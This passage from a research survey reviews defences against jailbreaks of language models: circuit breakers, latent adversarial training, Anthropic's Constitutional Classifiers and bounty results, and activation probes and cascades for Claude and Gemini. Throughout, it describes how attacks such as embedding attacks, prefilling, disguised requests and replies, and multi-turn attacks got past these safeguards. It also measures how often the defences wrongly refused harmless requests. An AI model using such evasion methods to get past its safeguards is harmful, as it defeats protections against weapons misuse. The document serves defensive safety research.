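Zou and colleagues tested the method on two small chat models, using requests from *HarmBench*. The models had not been trained on any of the attacks. The table shows attack success rates before and after circuit-breaker training.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Replies only | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
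| PAIR | Replies only | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| GCG | Weights | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Prefilling | Control over how the reply begins | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | Weights | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Altered activations | Weights | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

A Mistral model trained with R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack used in its training, slightly better than the circuit-breaker model did, with an attack success rate of 7.8%. But PAIR succeeded against it 59.9% of the time, and the average success rate across attacks was 31.7%. Circuit breakers therefore generalised much better than adversarial training against one attack.

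The models kept nearly all their ability. Llama's conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. But it refused 6.2% of a sample of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

The method also worked outside plain chat. It reduced the success rate of altered images designed to make an image-reading model comply with harmful requests, from 91.0% to 14.3%. In a test of AI agents where attackers forced the model to begin its reply by calling a software tool, the rate of harmful calls fell from 82% to 14%.

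Zou and colleagues had designed the defence for single exchanges, not long conversations. They also found that it protected best against harms similar to those in the training examples. When they split the examples into six categories and trained a model on each, broad categories such as illegal activities gave wider protection than narrow ones such as cybercrime.

### Latent adversarial training

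Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it disturbs them during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, start from the formula for ordinary adversarial training and move the perturbation δ from the input to a layer inside the model:

min_θ Σ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

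Here f is the part of the model before the perturbation, g is the part after it, and ε limits the size of δ. The other symbols are defined as before. A circuit breaker sets a target for the activations themselves, whereas this loss depends only on the model's output after the activations are perturbed.

Casper and colleagues disturbed the model's activations during training because they reasoned that a failure may be hard to find by searching through prompts but easier to trigger from inside, where the model represents ideas more compactly. They were not trying to stop attackers who can edit activations. Some of the disturbed states are ones that no prompt could produce, so the training may cover failures the developers haven't found. In some set-ups, however, the training made a language model more likely to show harmful behaviour that the researchers had planted in it.

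Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the perturbation a specific aim, which was to make the model produce a particular harmful answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses this method as a baseline and writes it as

min_θ max_δ [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

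where y is a refusal and ỹ is the harmful answer. The perturbation makes the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely, and the training does the reverse. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, a rule they reached by trying different choices.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with perturbed embeddings and ordinary refusal training. On Llama 3 8B, the combined method cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3% and prefilling's from 48.8% to 6.8%. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%. Refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate to 3.9% and prefilling's to 13.5%, but raised PAIR's to 14.3%. On Llama 2, the combined method used over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 and made it at least as robust on nearly every measure. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand,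 though they describe this as relatively difficult.

Latent adversarial training can change a model's internals in ways that researchers do not predict. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected it to spread refusal over many directions, which would make refusal harder to remove. Instead, refusal became more concentrated. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with about 54% in the original Llama 2 7B. When the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%, a difference within the margin of error. A model trained on perturbed embeddings refused clearly more, at 38.1%.

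Knowledge of internals can reduce the computation this training needs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranked the neurons in text classifiers by how active they were and how strongly they affected the loss. This ranking identifies the neurons that matter but doesn't explain what they do. Dropping the lowest quarter while searching for perturbations cut the computation per training step by about 20%. Adding a lighter way of updating the model brought the saving to 29.6%, but the classifiers became moderately less robust.

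### Later tests of circuit breakers

About a month after the original evaluation, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) overturned its strongest white-box result in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They improved the embedding attack, raising its success rate from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama. Roughly half of the increase came from a better search, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The rest came from allowing the attack up to 20 answers per request instead of one. They had doubted the original figures because an attack with no limit on its changes should nearly always succeed.

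They also point out that this attack is unrealistic against a closed commercial model because it requires the weights. It matters for models that people can download. Attackers have also succeeded with text alone. Schwinn and Geisler mention that outside testers were already finding jailbreaks by hand, and the Inpainting attack described earlier also beat circuit breakers.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against the same two kinds of model and measured what share of the attacks that worked without the defence were stopped by it. In 21 of the 26 combinations of attack and model, the defence stopped at least 60%. It added no tokens to a query and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks only slightly. But when the attacker worked gradually over several turns, it stopped 63% of successful attacks on Mistral and just 24% on Llama. That attack had succeeded 68% of the time on undefended Llama, so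 about half of all attempts on Llama would still work.

These are clear gains for a defence that takes almost no extra compute to run, but the tests used existing attacks. Xu and colleagues call for tests by attackers who know about the defence and target the model's internal representations.

Later work also found that circuit breakers made the model refuse more harmless requests than the first evaluation had shown. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks to the Llama model that Zou's team had released. It answered 52.4% of them, while the original Llama answered 92.0%. The first evaluation had missed most of this problem because its sample of real users' requests contained few such borderline cases. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers with different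 data, the model answered 89.2% and was almost as robust. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the choice of training examples.

### Successors and commercial use

Yousefpour and colleagues' own method, RepBend, also moves harmful activations away from their original values, but measures the movement by distance instead of angle. It also trains the model to have similar activations on different harmful requests, so that the model refuses consistently and is less likely to produce nonsense. A further loss term keeps the model's answers to safe prompts close to the original ones. Across eight attacks on Llama, the average success rate was 3.1% with RepBend and 8.0% with the released circuit-breaker model. The RepBend model answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

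An embedding attack succeeded against RepBend only 3.3% of the time, but this figure deserves the same suspicion as Zou's original one. RepBend's designers found that training on harmful data could undo the defence, and that results were sometimes sensitive to the weights of the loss terms. They also found by experiment that the method worked best from layer 20 onwards.

*X-Boundary* (2025) addresses false refusals more directly. It found that models trained without an explicit boundary between safe and harmful activations treated some safe requests as harmful because the two kinds of activations were close together. It added training that separates them. On Llama 3 8B, this method resisted an automated multi-turn attack as well as circuit breakers did and refused about 20 percentage points fewer harmless requests.

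One successor uses no harmful text. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies latent adversarial training to 66 statements from personality psychology. Attack success rates on *HarmBench* fell close to zero for plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak, with no loss on standard tests of ability. The proposed explanation is that a model's representations of personality share some structure with its avoidance of harm. Good results against known jailbreaks do not confirm this hypothesis about the model's internals.

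Circuit breakers have had some commercial use. In July 2024 Gray Swan (2024), a security company whose staff had developed the method, released Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations. Anyone could try Cygnet free on the web or pay to use it in software, although Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* describes it as a demonstration. The company also sells Cygnal, which Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* presents as runtime protection for AI agents that covers their actions as well as their words.

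### What the failures count against

Circuit breakers lowered the risk from most known attacks, and their designers needed only examples of text and a choice of layers to build them. Lowering risk therefore does not require a mechanistic explanation. It is less clear why the defence failed against other attacks. A model's internal states may be a poor place to intervene, or the designers may have failed because they intervened there without knowing how the model produces harmful output.

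The embedding attack is weak evidence on this. It also succeeded 100% of the time against three models without circuit breakers, and a filter outside the model would not stop an attacker who has the weights either. The text-only attacks are more informative.

If the inside of a model is the wrong place to intervene, a better explanation of how the model works should not help much, and defences that read only text should hold up better against attackers who adapt. If the problem is instead that we lack such an explanation, a good one should let us predict which attacks will succeed, and defences built on it should do better than others trained on the same examples.

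There is some evidence that mechanistic explanations help. From the HARC measurements, one would expect circuit breakers to struggle with requests presented as programming tasks, and in Xu and colleagues' tests they stopped only 29% of otherwise successful attacks of this kind on Llama. But they stopped 80% on Mistral, so the prediction may not carry over between models. ReFAT's advantage over training on perturbed embeddings was also clear on only one of three models. RepBend cut the average attack success rate by more than half compared with the released circuit breakers, without a better account of how the model computes harm.

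The failures may instead have occurred because the training examples did not cover enough. Zou's experiment with six categories of harm and the similar pattern in adversarial training both suggest this. If so, adding long conversations and disguised answers to the harmful examples should prevent many of the failures, whether or not anyone can explain the result. To separate these possibilities, researchers could train two defences on identical examples, choosing the layers and directions from a mechanistic explanation in one and by trial and error in the other. They could then give adaptive attackers the same budget against both.

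## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering by text alone

Anthropic has tested a text-only defence against thousands of hours of attacks by people paid to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two safety classifiers, one that screens users' messages to a chat model and one that screens the model's replies. The classifiers do not use the protected model's activations or change its weights. They cover only a few subjects, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks.

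### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English that sorts subjects into forbidden and allowed. For chemical weapons, for example, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, and explaining high-school chemistry is allowed. The team gave these rules to a language model that had not been trained to refuse. The model wrote requests covering every category, then answered them.

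The team removed accidental refusals, then made more examples from the rest by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests and answers. To cover a new subject, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

Adding training examples made from the allowed list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because they learned the boundary between allowed and disallowed content more precisely. A classifier with a less precise boundary has to let more attacks through to keep its false positive rate down.

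### Stopping a reply halfway

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a request is harmful. Output classification is harder because users see a reply appear word by word, and the system cannot retract what they have already seen. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

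The training loss adds up the errors at every position:

L = λ L_text + Σ_t L_BCE(y, p_t)

y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. L_BCE is −log p_t for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which stabilizes training, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the estimates for four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The system stops at the third token, so the lower fourth estimate has no effect. To match this, the team wanted to train on the running maximum, the highest estimate so far, which would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. But this corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. They therefore started with the separate estimates and gradually switched to the running maximum.

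Stopping a reply helps only if it happens before harmful material appears. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreaks, the output classifier stopped 117 too late.

Building this defence did not require anyone to explain how Claude produces a dangerous answer, or how the classifiers, which are also language models, recognise one.

### The two systems of January 2025

The paper's best-known figures come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype, but the low figures for extra refusals and compute come from a later version, which the team tested only with automated attacks.

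| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | Automated jailbreaks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra compute | High | 23.7% |

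Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The participants knew how the system was arranged, and most could resubmit after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying to break the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they claim only "over 3,000".

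None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at half detail. At full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but this was due to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak answering only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. To illustrate why partial leaks may not help a novice much, Sharma and colleagues worked through a procedure of 50 steps. An attacker completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. From the best participant's results, they assumed full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, so the average chance per step is

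0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, even though the filter leaked something on every question. But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each, while a real attacker who fails can go back and ask what went wrong. Willison's point also still applies to any harm that takes only one or two good answers.

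The team also compared the defence's layers on a sample of the participants' prompts. A version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and the normal version about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the normal version's rate to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low partly because many participants had changed what the questions meant. Even so, trained refusals did very little to stop these attackers, at least in this model.

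The later version's results show more about unfamiliar attacks, because the test included kinds of jailbreak left out of the training data. The output classifier did better on these than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these jailbreaks were new only to the input classifier, since the replies they produced looked much like those from other jailbreaks. This explanation fits the argument behind circuit breakers, applied to text instead of activations.

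The classifiers blocked few additional conversations overall, but they affected chemistry questions more. The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions and wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry problems. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the mistakes come from a classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

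### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants had to get it to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, because it required feeding in parts of an answer and making changes for some questions. The other two did not use any one technique that Anthropic counted as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

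The universal jailbreak needed only black-box access, but it is unclear how far the result applies to real use. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

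### Why two separate filters left gaps

A reply such as "use the second one, but wait an hour" is harmless after a question about paint, but could be dangerous after a question about poisons. An output classifier that receives only the reply cannot distinguish these cases. Conversely, an input classifier must judge a confusing request before the model's response is known.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers had exploited both weaknesses. Some disguised the request so that the input classifier missed it, and others disguised the reply so that it could be understood only alongside the prompt. The disguises also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. This loss provides some protection, but the gap between the two lower scores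 suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The team's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt first and then evaluates the prompt and reply together as the reply is generated. They used their existing input classifier without special training and gave it the reply as well, so the improvement came from the added information. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to process every reply.

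This diagnosis came from studying successful attacks and checking what text each classifier received. It used no analysis of circuits or directions, and it would apply to any chat model guarded in the same way, whatever its internals. The method resembles how software engineers map attackers' capabilities to find gaps between defences. Outside testers have helped Anthropic in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, American and British government teams could see the classifiers' scores while they attacked, and found more complex weaknesses by testing repeatedly over a long period.

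### What a handful of breaks can establish

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that successfully answer more than five of eight target questions. An answer succeeds if it scores at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards on a list of expected details. A high-risk vulnerability therefore need not be a universal jailbreak. The table also includes a version of the new design that uses less compute, in which a small exchange classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

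| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Rate per million | Compute compared with old design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the old one, but it rests on two events. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about λ = 4.2 vulnerabilities. If they turn up independently, the chance of finding two or fewer is

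e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 21%

This rises to about 25% when uncertainty in the old rate is also included. The comparison is therefore compatible with no improvement, and also with a much larger improvement than the table suggests.

The evidence on universal jailbreaks is just as limited. Attackers found four against the old design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. A single discovery is not enough to establish how long it typically takes to find one.

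Adding the third row strengthens the case a little. The two newer designs together had seven vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries. If they were no better than the old one, a result at least this favourable would occur about 8% of the time. But the team had changed the rewards and half the questions by then, and the old design protected a different model. The queries are also not independent, since one skilled attacker may have found several of the vulnerabilities.

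The best reason to believe in the improvement is that the count fits a specific explanation of what was wrong. The exchange classifier also refused fewer harmless requests than the old pair, so its robustness did not come from blocking more of everything. These results do not set an upper limit on what attackers can do. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-classifier sequence, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic has since added a probe of the model's activations that runs before the text classifier, mainly to save compute.

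### Filters anyone can download

Meta's Llama Guard and similar open filters also use language models to judge requests and replies, but are designed to cover many kinds of harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten open filters. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of prompts correctly overall, but only 33.8% of those that did not come from public datasets. It may have learned the style of the public prompts, although the new ones may also have been harder. Two other filters sometimes wrote harmful material instead of classifying the prompt.

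These results show that reading only text does not guarantee robustness, but they can't be compared directly with results for Anthropic's classifiers, which cover far fewer subjects and have faced different attacks. Much of the robustness of Anthropic's classifiers probably comes from their narrow subject, their large and varied training set, and repeated repairs after people broke them. Anthropic can also watch for people practising attacks on its classifiers, whereas attackers can practise in private on their own copy of an open filter.

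### Are the patches getting anywhere?

Some evidence supports the objection that filtering is an endless series of patches. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined.

The same report found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time to find in one model as in another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, describes a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. He attributes such gains to engineering work, since more capable models were barely more resistant. He also reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the protection does not extend to everything a model might refuse.

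Seven hours is not much for a determined expert, but it is a serious obstacle for a novice, who lacks the testers' skill and may lose their account in the process. The comparison also does not separate the effect of classifiers from that of other safeguards. Still, if patching were futile, the time needed should have stayed about the same.

Later evidence makes the number of hours a defence withstands harder to interpret. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that people spent 430 hours attacking Anthropic's biology classifiers and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anthropic's automated attacker then outdid human testers in 23 of 24 tests within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. If attackers get similar tools, they may break in an afternoon a defence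 that would take a person weeks, and the money or number of queries needed will be a better measure of its strength.

Patches also differ in how much they fix. Training a classifier on one successful prompt may stop only close variants of it, whereas letting the classifier read both sides of a conversation removed a blind spot that many attacks could use. The second patch is closer to a stack canary than to a bug fix because it guards against a class of attacks, though it is far less exact. It required an understanding of how the filter was arranged and how attackers were exploiting it, but not of the model's internals.

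Anthropic does not rely on the classifiers alone. The safeguards plan it published in May 2025, when it first deployed them with a new model, also includes later review of conversations, access controls, a bounty programme and rapid repairs. Even so, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors until April 2026, so the contractors would not have needed a jailbreak to get past them.

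## Probes on internal activations, and whether interpretable features do better

Anthropic and Google both protect their models with probes, which rely on internal signals that nobody has interpreted. If these probes keep working in deployment, a defence can benefit from a model's internals without anyone understanding them. Understanding them might still improve the probes, and researchers have tested this by building probes from interpretable features.

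### A weighted sum over every layer

A text classifier has to process the whole conversation itself, although the protected model has already done much of the same work. A probe reuses the model's results. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who designed the exchange classifier, describe a probe for Claude in the same paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. After each token t, the system joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, ψ_t, and computes a score:

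z_t = W · ψ_t + b

W contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The formula p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−z_t)) turns the score z_t into a probability of harm. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −3 gives 5%.

This takes very little computation. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the list has 188,416 entries. Each entry needs one multiplication and one addition, or about 377,000 operations per token in total. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

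The team trained the probe on all of Claude's layers rather than choosing layers from a theory of where Claude represents harm. On recorded jailbreaks, about 1.4% of attacks got past this probe, and probes that used fewer layers always did worse.

A single token can have a misleadingly high score, as the word "poison" might in a detective story. During training, the team therefore averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens:

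z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Much shorter and much longer averages both let more attacks through. In use, the system replaces this average with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it only has to store one number between tokens.

### Why a harmless opening should not count against the probe

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. Suppose two people start by asking how fermentation works, then one asks about baking bread and the other about growing a dangerous bacterium. The two exchanges have the same opening but opposite labels. If every token counts equally in the loss, the loss is lowest when the probe gives the harmless opening a 50% probability of harm.

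Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoided this by giving more weight to positions with high scores:

L = Σ_t w_t L_BCE(y, p̄_t), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, p̄_t is the probability calculated from the averaged score, and L_BCE penalizes wrong probabilities in the same way as for the text classifiers. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores, and the team set it to 1.

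If the averaged scores at four positions are −3, −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets 98% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss from weighting all four positions equally.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with more weight on high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.32 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 0.57 | 2.09 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was correct to give the opening a low score and raise the score when the harm appeared, but equal weights would penalise it for the low opening score. If the exchange is harmless, the high final score is a false alarm that would cut off a legitimate reply, and the new weights penalise that mistake heavily.

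Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each reduced the number of successful attacks, and doing both worked best. The combination also outperformed training on the highest score so far, which Anthropic had done for its earlier output classifier. These improvements came from considering how a filter should treat a reply that arrives word by word, which doesn't require knowing how Claude represents a dangerous answer.

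### Sending suspicious exchanges to a text classifier

The probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its reply. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of −0.25. If the system blocked exchanges with scores above 0, it would let this one continue, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive score.

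This two-stage arrangement is called a cascade. Its first stage can be much more sensitive than a filter that blocks people directly, because a false alarm only triggers another check. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations ended in a refusal.

If the probe uses C₁ units of compute per exchange, the text classifier uses C₂, and the probe escalates a fraction f of exchanges to the classifier, the average compute per exchange is C₁ + fC₂. With C₁ close to zero and f at 5.5%, the cascade needs about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the text classifier on every exchange. The whole system adds 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's old pair of input and output classifiers did. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the addition at about 1%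 of the compute used to run the model.

People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. That rate, about 5 per million attempts, was the lowest of any system the team tested. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

The rate is still uncertain because it rests on a single event. The preceding system, which used two text classifiers in sequence, had 8.8 vulnerabilities per million attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced λ = 1.74 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been

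e^(−λ) (1 + λ) ≈ 48%

So the result gives almost no evidence that the probe made the system more robust than its predecessor. Against the older pair of input and output classifiers, the same calculation gives about 12%, which is suggestive but weak. The attackers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is also limited evidence of robustness, because they had found none in the preceding system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did.

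The new probe system was not the best at avoiding refusals either. Its refusal rate was 0.05% in December 2025, when Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything. That was lower than the old pair's rate, but about 140 refusals per million queries higher than the rate for the two text classifiers in sequence. The probe system's clearest advantage is that it needs only about an eighth of the computing that sequence uses.

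Anthropic has kept the design for later models. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reported in June 2026 that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 also screen the model's activations first, then use a classifier for the final decision. In its documentation for the model, Anthropic described breaking these safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

### Different errors from the same examples

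The combined system should be more robust mainly because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared them on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used for training. On its own, the probe stopped more attacks than a very small text classifier and almost as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. They also beat a pair of text classifiers, which needs more computation.

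Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that explains why such a combination helps. If two detectors miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and with a correlation of 1 the second detector adds nothing. In Anthropic's data, the probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

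This is more surprising because the team trained the probe on labels produced by a text classifier, and found that the original labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. The probe therefore needed no definition of harm beyond one that a text classifier could supply. It adds different evidence for the same judgement, taken from the protected model's own processing of the conversation. This may help because Claude has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, so its activations may represent a meaning that a smaller text classifier misses. The team did not test this explanation, and the system works whether or not it is right.

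But these comparisons used recorded attacks from attackers who were not trying to fool the probe. The team also chose the best weights for combining the scores on the same data they used to measure the result. This slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a harsher test on two small open models with seven safeguards, including two linear probes and a separate safety classifier. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests got through. They also ran two independent attacks on the undefended model, which largely succeeded on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation between failures was not clearly different from that for any pair of safeguards. Much of the overlap in failures occurred because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The experiment shows that two detectors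 can work in very different ways and still fail on largely the same requests, but it does not show that this happens with the probes and text classifiers in Anthropic's system.

They also found that adding up the results of separate tests can mislead. Based on those results, the complete set of safeguards should have wrongly refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. More attacks also got through than expected, wherever there was enough data to tell. Anthropic's bounty programme avoids this problem because people attacked the assembled system.

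### What failed when the inputs changed

Anthropic had tried detectors that needed less computing in 2025, before it built the cascade. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several kinds on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for help with biological weapons. They tested the detectors on requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and on prompts from human attackers. The better probes did at least as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computing as the protected model. A classifier made by retraining only the model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much.

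A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt performed worse than even the smallest separate classifier. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues fixed this without retraining the probe. They scored each token separately, took a moving average that gave half its weight to the newest score, and used the highest value it reached.

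They warned that nobody had attacked these detectors directly. A cascade could also create a new weakness, because if an attacker gets the low-compute first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger second stage.

Google DeepMind faced the problem of long inputs on a larger scale. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to filter because many legitimate security questions look almost the same. They trained the probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens.

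If a 900,000-token prompt contains a 100-token harmful passage whose tokens each score 5, and every other token scores −1, the average score is −0.9993, almost the same as if the passage were missing. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5. But taking the highest value makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts, because harmless text has more chances to score high by accident.

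The table shows both problems. Its last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to judge the text. The team set the probes' thresholds so that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
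|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Redesigned attention probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

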